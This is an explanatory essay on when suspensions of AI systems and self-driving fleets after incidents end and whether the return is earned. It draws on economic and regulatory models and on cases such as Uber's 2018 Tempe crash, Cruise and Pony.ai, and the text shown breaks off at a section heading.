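# What determines whether a suspension of an AI system after an incident lasts

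## What a suspension is and the ways it can end

A suspension of an AI system is a stop to its use, testing or training that leaves open whether the system will come back. Companies suspend their own systems after an accident or a scandal, and regulators sometimes order a suspension. Outcomes vary widely. In March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Nine months later Uber's self-driving cars were back on public roads, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Uber is testing self-driving cars on city streets again*. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, the robotaxi company of General Motors (GM), and Cruise never got them back.

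Whether only the second suspension lasted depends on what "lasts" means. Some related terms, especially "recall" and "withdrawal", are just as ambiguous.

### Kinds of stop, and who can order them

A regulator that grants a permit to operate can usually take it away. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues self-driving companies separate permits for testing with a safety driver, who is ready to take the wheel, for testing without a driver, and for deployment to the public. It suspended Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits but not its safety-driver permit. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and made reinstatement depend on Cruise meeting a list of requirements, or restart conditions, "to the department's satisfaction".

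Until 2026 the California DMV had few options between doing nothing and stopping a company's driverless cars altogether. Its new rules let it cut the size of a fleet or limit where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company can ask the agency to lift such a restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the fault, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. The DMV can still revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. The rules do not define that phrase, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026),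 so the agency has wide discretion over when to stop a company's cars and probably over when to let them return.

Where a system needs no permit, its developer usually controls whether it runs. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposed incident-response framework for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), lists the options for a model that customers reach through the developer's own service. They range from blocking individual users, through limiting what the model can do, to pulling it from the market, cutting the power and deleting it. The last option, a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it, is the only one that includes a condition for restarting.

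A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. Generally only the developer can do this, because it requires control of the servers. A rollback is less disruptive than a shutdown because users keep a working product, but it only solves the problem if the older version lacks the fault. When nobody knows whether it does, *Deployment Corrections* has the developer withdraw the earlier versions too.

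The EU and the US define recall and withdrawal differently. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a withdrawal keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall takes back, switches off or disables a system that organisations already have. US drug and device law distinguishes the two by how serious the violation is. The eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, defines a recall as a firm's "removal or correction" of a product that breaks the law seriously enough for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against it. A correction can be a repair or a new label, and the product can stay where it is. A "market withdrawal" involves a minor violation or none. The firm can start a recall itself, or the FDA can request or order one, according to the agency's *Recalls Background and Definitions*.

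A company can recall a product that nobody ever stops using. The everyday sense of withdrawal, removal from use with no return planned, is more useful than either legal sense for comparing cars, drugs and chatbots. Makers and regulators can both withdraw products, and some withdrawn products return anyway.

### Two senses of "lasts"

A suspension can last in the sense that it stays in force for a long time, or in the sense that it stays in force until somebody has dealt with the cause of the incident. Safety depends on the second. A long suspension can still end before anybody has dealt with the cause, and a suspension can be short because somebody dealt with the cause quickly.

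In October 2021, a test car from the self-driving company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California, and the DMV quickly took away the company's permit. According to the California State Assembly paper, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, found that tiny rounding discrepancies had caused a diagnostic check to falsely detect a mismatch in the car's location data. The automated driving system shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately after the crash. NHTSA judged the fix sufficient and saw no need to take the three affected vehicles off the road permanently.

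Pony.ai did not have a permit again until late 2022. If the DMV had let the cars back a few weeks after the crash, once NHTSA had examined the fix, the suspension would have been short and would still have lasted until after the problem that caused it was fixed. The extra months may have served another purpose, but nothing in the Assembly's account suggests that they improved the repair.

By contrast, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, resumed its freeway rides without having removed the fault that led it to suspend them. It stopped the rides in May 2026 because its cars had driven into closed construction zones. It resumed them later that year, and in November three cars entered another closure, as Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

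Cruise's suspension was permanent in the first sense, but the question in the second sense was never answered, because nobody had to show that the driverless cars were fit to return. GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed and a more competitive market, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*.

A longer suspension is not always safer. Waymo says that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, each month that a repaired fleet stays parked puts more people in human-driven cars, which crash more often. Investigators need time to find a cause, which is a reason to continue a suspension until the investigation and repair are finished, but not a reason to prefer long suspensions in general.

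### Four endings

Some suspended systems never return to use. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations give up harmful algorithms, calls this abandonment, which it defines as a decision "from above" to stop developing or using a system, usually after "calls from below". The study distinguishes abandonment from repair, which tries to improve the system. Cruise fits the definition only loosely, since GM's stated reasons were commercial. Ford had closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, two years earlier because it did not expect a profit for years. Mathews reported in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (2024) that by the end of 2024 every American carmaker except Tesla had given up on robotaxis. A permanent exit after an incident is therefore weak evidence that the incident or the regulator caused it.

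For other systems, a regulator or the maker itself sets conditions that must be met before the restart. How well this works depends on the conditions. A company can meet a condition such as waiting sixty days or replacing a manager and still bring the product back with the same fault.

A system can also return without conditions, when its maker decides that it is time. The maker may have repaired it properly, but without a stated requirement or published evidence, an outsider cannot tell whether it did or just became impatient.

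The remaining ending is a return, conditional or unconditional, followed by a recurrence, meaning another incident of the same kind. This ending becomes apparent only later. The DMV also suspended Pony.ai over safety violations involving its test drivers, but those violations had nothing to do with rounding errors, so they do not count as a recurrence of the 2021 crash.

An incident may not recur after a suspended system returns even if the problem remains, because systems often come back at small scale, and low use alone makes incidents rare. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates the harm a system causes per use from its exposure, or how much people use it, because a raw count of incidents mixes the two. Suppose a car enters a closed work zone once per million miles on average, and the company brings back a few cars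 that drive 100,000 miles in total in their first months. Even if nobody has fixed the problem, there is about a 90 percent chance of no incident in that time.

### What makes a return earned

Because a quiet few months prove so little, the judgement has to rest on what happened before the restart and on how the restart was set up. An earned return has five parts:

1. Somebody has identified the cause. "The model behaved unexpectedly" describes an incident and does not explain it. The cause can also lie in the organisation, for instance in how it trains its safety drivers.
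2. The remedy acts on that cause. A fix to something nearby, or a general promise to invest in safety, leaves the fault in place.
3. Evidence shows that the remedy works. Usually this means tests under the conditions that produced the failure, along with a check that the repair has not broken something else.
4. A party that does not gain from the restart has verified the remedy. A regulator normally qualifies. An auditor whom the company pays is a weaker case, though still better than the company's own word.
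5. The system returns in stages, at reduced scale or under tighter limits, with a stated trigger for stopping it again.

The closest precedent is the recovery stage in *Deployment Corrections*, which calls for a root-cause analysis, extensive testing before redeployment, and "an extremely high bar" for any model capable of catastrophic failure. Ideally, the testing would include outside auditors and red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. One of the paper's invented scenarios includes a trigger like the one in the fifth part. If users mark more than 3 percent of a model's answers as unsatisfactory, access shuts off automatically for nearly everyone. Fixing the number in advance is useful because the company doesn't have to debate the threshold during an incident.

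A waited-out return has none of these parts. Time passes or attention fades, and the system comes back with no evidence that the risk fell. Many real cases fall in between. Pony.ai does well on the first two parts, since investigators traced the crash to a specific error and the company corrected it. NHTSA's acceptance of the fix is the independent check. The third part is less certain, because the Assembly's paper reports NHTSA's verdict but not the tests behind it. The fifth is partly met. The DMV staged the return by requiring a safety driver when it restored the permit, but the paper mentions no trigger for a second stop.

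The test could fairly be called too strict. The Pony.ai fault was a few lines of code that engineers could identify, but the cause of a large language model's misbehaviour may be far harder to find, and a strict reading of the first part could keep a useful system suspended indefinitely. *Deployment Corrections* accepts something close to that for the worst cases, recommending that a developer with no robust fix look for alternatives to redeployment, including decommissioning. For lesser harms, it seems more reasonable to let strength in one part of the test make up for weakness in another, for example by placing very tight limits on use while the cause remains uncertain. The developer should describe such a return as only partly earned.

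### Why the known cases are few and lopsided

There are several kinds of evidence on how suspensions end, and they measure different things. Incentive models calculate what a company would gain by restarting, given assumptions about its rivals and costs, but contain no actual cases. Accident and permit files give detailed causes and dates, but only for a handful of companies. The California State Assembly paper finds that the DMV had acted against only two, Pony.ai and Cruise, since it began authorising self-driving cars. Withdrawn drugs are numerous enough to count, but a drug can't be patched overnight the way software can. Outsiders can watch how a deployed chatbot's behaviour changes without learning why its maker changed it. Government orders usually give reasons, while a company's disclosures come from the party that wants to restart. A pause commitment, a developer's published promise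 to stop training or releasing models under stated circumstances, is untested until those circumstances arise.

The recorded cases are also a skewed sample. Before an incident enters a public database, someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and the report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as a funnel and give two examples of incidents that pass through easily: an American chatbot producing shocking output that goes viral, and a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates. Most public knowledge about suspensions comes from these two kinds of case. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how organisations respond to AI harms, warns that incident data tend to reflect how people report incidents more than how often they occur. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which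 analyses 1,901 incidents, adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

Suspensions are even less well documented than incidents. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a crowdsourced repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for responses such as suspension, withdrawal or removal, and found 143 cases. On reading them, they kept 91 in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system, 85 percent of them after deployment. They excluded the other 52, some because no AI system was involved and some because the maker had updated the system or brought it back. The paper doesn't give a separate count of the systems that were brought back. Even a full count would give a poor estimate of how often systems return, because an entry that records a suspension may never record the restart.

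Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners, and the 28 whose answers they used described 12 abandoned projects. Many of these had stopped before launch because of poor data, cost or a change of priorities. Ethical concerns seldom came up, though they contributed to 81 of the 91 public cases. Little of this would reach a newspaper, and the law does little to make it public. California requires frontier developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, and the EU AI Act requires reports of serious ones to the authorities, but as of May 2026 neither law required anyone to publish the reports, Mengesha and colleagues note.

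A company that switches off a model on a Friday and restores it on Monday may leave no public record of either decision. Outsiders mostly know about suspensions that reporters, regulators or courts were watching, and a company under such scrutiny has more reason to find the cause and prove that its fix works. The known cases may therefore make earned returns look more common than they are.

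## Models of why the party that stopped will want to restart

A company that switches off a product loses money every week the product stays off. In return, it lowers the chance of another incident, but nobody can see the incidents it prevents. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly focusing on governments, negotiators and drug regulators. Their models give some indication of when an AI suspension will end and whether anybody will have dealt with the cause by then.

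### Time inconsistency

A plan can be the best one when somebody announces it and stop being the best once other people have acted on it. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it would like to announce that it will never pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, it makes sense to protect them. People foresee this and build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams.

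Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice in each period, given what has already happened and given that later policymakers will choose in the same way. In their two-period version, people's first-period decisions depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. The second-period policymaker takes those decisions as fixed and chooses the best policy from there. The best overall plan would also count the effect of the second-period policy on first-period decisions, so the two plans differ unless that effect is zero or makes no difference to anyone's welfare. They differ even if the policymaker weighs the whole future correctly, because by the second period that effect is already in the past.

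A developer's promise to suspend a system after a serious incident "until we understand the cause" has the same structure. The promise is useful in advance, because customers sign up and regulators hold off on stricter rules. Once an incident happens, those benefits are already in hand, and the developer compares what it would lose by keeping the system off with the risks ahead. The model predicts that the developer will restart sooner than it promised unless something binds it, even if the promise was sincere. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the original result holds even in a society of identical households, where no one has conflicting goals. A broken promise to pause is therefore fairly weak evidence that the developer never meant it.

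Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone notices a deviation, and procedures that make the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". That exception is awkward for suspensions because they usually begin in an emergency. A developer needs to be able to stop a system within the hour, but that doesn't mean it should be able to change the condition for restarting it in the same week.

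### A worked example

The following numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. A firm has suspended its system and must choose t, the number of weeks to wait. Each week costs it $5 million. When it restarts, there is a chance p(t) of a recurrence, which would cost the firm L(t). In millions of dollars, it minimises

5t + p(t)L(t)

In case A, engineers are repairing the fault. The chance of recurrence, p, starts at 20 percent and falls as they work, so p = 0.20e^(-t/10), while the firm's loss from a recurrence, L, stays at 500. In case B, nobody repairs the fault and p stays at 0.20. But the press and the public lose interest, so a recurrence would hurt the firm less, and L = 500e^(-t/10).

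The expected loss, p times L, is 100e^(-t/10) in both cases. The firm gains by waiting as long as this loss is falling by more than $5 million per week, so in both cases it restarts at t = 10 ln 2, or 6.9 weeks, with a total expected cost of $84.7 million. The chance of recurrence on that date is 0.10 in case A and 0.20 in case B, so an observer cannot tell from the length of a suspension whether the firm made a recurrence less likely or only waited.

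The two cases differ for people outside the firm. Suppose a recurrence would also do $1,500 million of harm to outsiders that the firm never has to pay for. Counting that harm moves the best restart date in case A to 20.8 weeks. It doesn't change the best date in case B, because without a repair the expected harm to outsiders is $300 million whenever the firm restarts.

| What decides the date | Case A: repair | Case B: fading attention |
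|---|---|---|
| Firm's own costs, $5 million a week | 6.9 weeks, risk 0.10 | 6.9 weeks, risk 0.20 |
| Firm's own costs, $10 million a week | 0 weeks, risk 0.20 | 0 weeks, risk 0.20 |
| Rule: no return until p is at most 0.05 | 13.9 weeks, risk 0.05 | never |
| Everyone's costs, $5 million a week | 20.8 weeks, risk 0.025 | 6.9 weeks, risk 0.20 |

A rule that forbids a return until p is at most 0.05 distinguishes the two cases, which no fixed waiting period can do. In case A, it also gives a return date fairly close to the best one. The total expected cost, including harm to outsiders, is $235 million if the firm picks the date, $169 million under the rule and $154 million with the best date.

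### Rivals who keep going

The table's second row shows how competition can widen the gap between the date the firm chooses and the date that would be best for everyone. Customers who switch to a rival during a suspension may never come back, which raises the firm's cost for each week it waits. At $10 million a week, the first week of waiting reduces the expected loss by only about $9.5 million, so the firm restarts immediately with the full 20 percent risk. If the rival gains whatever the firm loses, the switch costs society nothing overall, and the best date for everyone stays at 20.8 weeks.

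Models of AI races add a prize for arriving first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues with showing in 2016 how such a prize can weaken the incentive to be safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more surprisingly, that if an AI catastrophe would hit every competitor, the loss cancels out when a competitor compares going first with going second, because it lowers both payoffs. Standard investment theory, by contrast, advises delay when a mistake would be very harmful and irreversible. In the worked example, suppose a rival is running a similar system that would cause the same disaster with the same probability. Then the firm's own waiting barely changes p, and its best date to restart is zero even if each week of waiting costs very little.

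Whether the party that stopped will want to restart depends mainly on whether its stopping alone reduces the danger. In most incidents so far, it does. A robotaxi company that parks its cars prevents its own crashes, and its own reputation suffers if they crash again. For catastrophic risks, models reach different conclusions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium if the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the benefit of winning safely. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two firms advance under a common risk of disaster and can keep racing forever only if that risk is low. The desire to restart therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the competitors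 believe the technology to be.

Whether a pause lasts also depends on what developers can see of one another. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals observe an AI firm's internal capabilities only after a lag, to represent the gap between what firms have released and what they have internally. A developer that withdraws a public model may still be training its successor, and a competitor that suspects this has little reason to slow down. Some developers' pause policies make exceptions if rivals carry on.

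### Binding oneself in advance

If a sincere promise isn't enough, a firm can try to make breaking it expensive. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that makes him forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He can then truthfully tell the seller that a higher price isn't worth it to him. A developer could similarly sign a contract that imposes a large penalty for restarting the system before meeting a stated condition.

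Schelling points out that the seller can get out of the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it. A promise to pause has the same weakness if the person who can release the developer from it also wants the product back, as a board of directors or a large customer might. Another way to commit is through what he calls the "right to be sued", which lets a company make promises that others will believe, even though it looks like a burden. A developer's promise not to restart prematurely would be more credible if customers or a state could sue it for doing so.

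Most developers rely on their reputations instead. Schelling argues that this works only if outsiders can observe both the promise and the outcome, so a quiet restart does little harm to a firm's reputation. He also advises tying commitments to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, and leaving little room for judgement. "No return until an outside laboratory has run these 500 tests and reported no failures" is better in this respect than "no return until the system is safe". When the limits are vague, both sides may prefer to decide that nobody has crossed them. Someone who wants to back out of a commitment looks for a way to reinterpret it so that they seem to have kept it. A firm that restarts early is therefore more likely to say that it has met its condition than that it has dropped it. As of December 2025, most developers had no clear, binding commitment to halt development, according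 to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### What a regulator wants

A regulator has its own interests during a suspension, although it doesn't lose revenue. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), the best-known account of how regulators should deal with companies, recommends tit-for-tat, in which the agency cooperates until a firm cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it cooperates again. The agency's responses form a pyramid. Most cases end at the bottom, with persuasion. Above that come warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss.

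An agency is weak if its only sanction is the most severe one, at the top of the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite's example is taking a television station off the air, which is so drastic that an agency can hardly ever do it, and the stations know this. The theory predicts that suspensions will be rare where they are the only tool, and it supports the milder options that California added in 2026.

A regulator that follows tit-for-tat lifts a suspension once the firm cooperates. This works if the firm was suspended for hiding evidence, because cooperation corrects the offence. But after a technical fault, the regulator may let the system back too soon, since a firm can hand over every log and still not know why its car failed to stop.

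Ayres and Braithwaite also give a reason to distrust the worked example. Braithwaite interviewed executives whose companies had gone through scandals and found that they cared about their reputations even when the publicity did little financial damage. Nursing home managers often agreed to expensive changes where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Some firms will therefore wait longer to restart than their own costs justify, so the 6.9 weeks indicates the pressure on a firm to restart more than it predicts when the firm will do so.

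In *Protection without Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004) argues that reputation also makes regulators cautious. In his model, a drug regulator revises its estimate of a drug's danger as trial results come in, and it can approve the drug at any time. A later recall would not restore its reputation, because the recall would reveal to everyone that the approval had been a mistake. Waiting for more data therefore has a value of its own, so the regulator sets a stricter threshold for approval than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would give. This extra strictness decreases as the regulator's uncertainty about the danger falls.

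Pressure from patients raises the payoff from approval and shortens the wait. A company that has submitted many drugs also tends to get faster approvals because the regulator is less uncertain about it, and up to a point this holds even if its safety record is below average. Carpenter models first approvals, but ending a suspension looks similar because the regulator again puts its name to a product that may cause harm. If the model also applies to suspensions, regulators will be slow to reinstate products, but less slow when the product is popular or they know the company well, so two systems with equally good repairs could return months apart.

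Getting a regulator to suspend something it has approved may be just as hard. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, observes that the FDA office that approved a drug kept legal authority over it afterwards, though that office had the least reason to revisit the decision. The agency could not fine companies that failed to carry out promised safety studies. It could suspend a drug's approval, but political pressure and the harm suspension would do to patients discouraged this. The same office might be eager to reinstate a suspended drug, since a successful return would vindicate its original judgement. The theory doesn't predict whether this motive would be stronger than the reluctance to suspend.

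### Defaults and the burden of proof

Some suspensions end on a set date unless somebody renews them. Others, such as an FDA clinical hold on a drug trial, continue until somebody shows that they should end. In the worked example, an eight-week suspension that lapses automatically ends with a risk of 0.09 in case A and 0.20 in case B. The regulator would have to notice the difference and renew the suspension in case B before the deadline. If the suspension instead continued by default, the system in case B would stay off until the firm had evidence to support restarting it.

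The default, meaning what happens if no one makes a decision, matters most when the evidence is poor, because neither side can then prove much and the default takes effect. Schelling notes that a party that prefers the status quo can win by being unavailable for negotiation. Delay helps a firm whose suspension is about to lapse, but if the suspension is open-ended, it helps a regulator that would rather not decide.

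The default also affects how much evidence there will be. The firm usually has the logs, the engineers and the test equipment, so it makes sense to give it a reason to use them. Carpenter reports that drug companies respond "quickly and completely" when the FDA asks for more data before approval. After approval, they have much less reason to. By September 2004, companies had not begun 68 percent of the 1,191 post-approval studies they had committed to carry out. Some may not have been due yet, so the figure probably overstates the delay, but the contrast with how companies respond before approval is still large.

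Putting the burden of proof on the firm has side effects. Carpenter proves that some products never win approval, even when the regulator has no power to reject them, because the estimate of danger never falls far enough. An open-ended suspension can become a withdrawal in the same way, without anyone deciding to withdraw the system. Delay also hurts small companies more, since a start-up may run out of money while a large firm waits. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, stress that a regulator's mistakes depend on which products companies choose to submit, and that companies choose with the regulator's likely response in mind. A strict, predictable test might discourage firms with weak repairs from applying, while an unpredictable one could also discourage firms with good repairs.

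A deadline for the regulator is a possible compromise. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees and the FDA rules on applications within a fixed time, originally twelve months for standard reviews and six for priority ones. The company still has the burden of proof, but the regulator can no longer block a drug by delaying its decision. Deadlines also carry a risk. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Carpenter traces flaws in American drug review to this law. For a suspended AI system, the safer version would require the regulator to answer the firm's application by a deadline, and the suspension would continue if the answer were no.

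### The cost of waiting too long

Keeping a useful system off can also lead to deaths. In case A of the worked example, if the $5 million a week fairly measures what the public loses, a suspension of about 46 weeks does as much harm overall as letting the firm restart when it chooses, at 6.9 weeks, and a suspension of a full year does more.

Critics of the FDA think that regulators systematically err toward delay. The victims of a bad drug are visible and the agency hears about them, but people who die because it held back a good drug don't know that the drug would have saved them. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that wrongly holding back drugs therefore draws little public pressure, so the error does not correct itself. The free-market think tank FEE cites a study of how much risk of approving an ineffective drug the agency should accept. The usual standard is 2.5 percent,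 while the study's optimum for trials in pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, is 27.9 percent. The study also finds the FDA slightly too lax in some cases. These arguments are about approving drugs, but they suggest that a restart threshold such as 0.05 should be looser where people have no good alternative to the suspended system.

The alternatives to a suspended system can change during the suspension. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises the FDA for interrupting use of the vaccine Rotarix over traces of a pig virus. The FDA did so partly because a rival vaccine was available. The rival's maker then found DNA fragments from two pig viruses in its own product, and the FDA rescinded its order on Rotarix. The agency had learned that the substitute was no cleaner, which made the suspension look less worthwhile. Rotarix had not been repaired, and its return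 was not a case of fading attention.

Delay can draw pressure, however, when the people who lose from it know who they are and can organise. Carpenter points to AIDS patients, whose campaigns in the 1980s and early 1990s sped up drug approvals. By this reasoning, a regulator that suspends a popular chatbot should expect complaints within hours. One that suspends a fleet of unusually safe self-driving cars will hear from the passengers but not from the pedestrians whom human drivers hit while the fleet is off the road.

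### What the models leave out

The rule in the worked example depends on p, the chance of recurrence, which usually nobody can measure. To show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that p is at most 0.05, a firm would need 59 comparable restarts without a failure, but it has only one restart and needs the answer beforehand. A workable restart condition therefore has to rely on tests that recreate the incident. A firm can pass those tests without having removed the fault, particularly if it knows them in advance.

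The smooth curve in case A, in which repairs reduce risk by a fixed percentage each week, is also unrealistic. The risk may stay the same for months and then drop in an afternoon when an engineer finds the bug, or the attempted repair may introduce a new fault. So a firm that has waited 6.9 weeks may have made the system no safer, even though it believes its engineers have made progress.

Political pressure is harder to model. Carpenter includes it as a fixed payoff for approving a given drug, but after an AI incident it can reverse within weeks. Right after a death, officials may face demands to keep a system off regardless of the evidence. Once news coverage declines, they hear mostly from the company and its users. The attention that fades in case B therefore fades for the regulator too, and the regulator, which is supposed to insist on a repair, may stop insisting at about the time the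 firm most wants to restart.

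## Uber's self-driving tests after the 2018 death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber employed the woman in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

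The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took twenty months to investigate the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash and describes what Uber changed before it resumed testing. Readers can therefore compare the cause of the crash with the remedy in unusual detail.

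### Nine months off the road

Uber stopped testing on public roads in all its test cities the day after the crash. On 26 March, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's tests in his state indefinitely. He wrote in a letter that he had expected public safety to be Uber's top priority and that the crash was an "unquestionable failure" to meet that expectation, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars*.

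Uber's permit to test self-driving cars in California was about to expire, and the company let it lapse at the end of March, so the state did not need to suspend it. The DMV wrote that any new application would have to address the investigations into the Arizona crash, according to Carolyn Said's *Uber Won't Renew Driverless Permit in California After Fatal Crash*. Uber said it had not reapplied because it knew the state would not consider an application until the investigation was over. The lapse therefore had much the same effect as an open-ended suspension, and it was up to Uber to make the case for resuming tests.

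In May, Uber permanently closed its Arizona programme, regardless of what investigators might find, and said it hoped to resume testing in Pittsburgh that summer. Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018) reports that Pittsburgh's mayor, William Peduto, said he had learned of the plan from social media. He insisted that the cars stay off the streets until the federal investigation was complete. He also wanted a 25 mph limit, so that a pedestrian would be more likely to survive being hit.

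Reports differ on what Uber was waiting for before it resumed testing. CNN (2018) reported that the company would resume once the NTSB had released its preliminary report, while a separate Fortune (2018) article said it would wait for the whole investigation. Waiting only for the preliminary report would have been a weak restart condition, because that report, released on 24 May, did not establish a probable cause. Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, told staff that the company was working to get back on the road "as soon as possible", according to Intelligent Transport's *Uber's self-driving programme shut down in Arizona*.

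The summer restart of self-driving tests did not happen. In July the cars returned to Pittsburgh with people driving them, Roads & Bridges reported. Pennsylvania published its first guidance on testing self-driving cars the same month, and state officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced it. Uber applied for a permit under the guidance, and the state's approval took effect on 17 December. The cars were driving themselves again three days later.

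Mayor Peduto had wanted the federal investigation to finish first, and it still had eleven months to run. By then the city no longer insisted on that condition, though the mayor did get the 25 mph limit he wanted. His spokesman said that Uber had accepted the state's guidelines and met the city's expectations, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### What the software did in 5.6 seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object. It switched between those two labels several times before labelling her a bicycle, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

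These changes of label mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its type and past positions, and it discarded the past positions whenever the type changed. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. As a result, it tracked a woman walking steadily across the road for about four seconds without predicting that she would reach the car's lane. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk and would have had to infer this from her movement. Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians.

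The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Avoiding a collision would by then have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 0.71 g, while police estimated that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road. Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, because false alarms could cause violent stops. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her that it had begun. After the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber's design ruled out hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and began planning a gentle slowdown with 0.2 seconds left.

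Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. It was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes were not able to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

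### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The operator in the Tempe crash had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not taken this problem seriously enough. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the staff in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the footage. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, so Uber had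 good reason to suspect a wider problem before the crash. It dismissed nine of the operators and retrained the other nine.

Uber's self-driving unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no safety experience. The NTSB attributed the poor risk assessment and supervision to this "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing as a contributing factor.

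By the time of the restart, Uber had changed something in response to each of these findings about its own conduct:

| What the NTSB found | What Uber changed | Evidence that the change works |
|---|---|---|
| Software discarded an object's past positions when its label changed | It keeps them | Uber's simulation of the crash |
| Software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | It can | The same simulation |
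| One-second delay before emergency braking, and no hard braking just to soften a crash | Uber removed both restrictions | Uber reported no extra false alarms at up to 25 mph |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | It stays on, after Uber changed its radar frequencies | Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's track test |
| One operator per car, with little supervision | Two per car, with a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor if the driver looks away | The NTSB said it "begins to address" the problem |
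| No safety department or plan | A separate safety department, and a safety management system due by 2024 | Unfinished at the restart |

### Two cars on a one-mile loop

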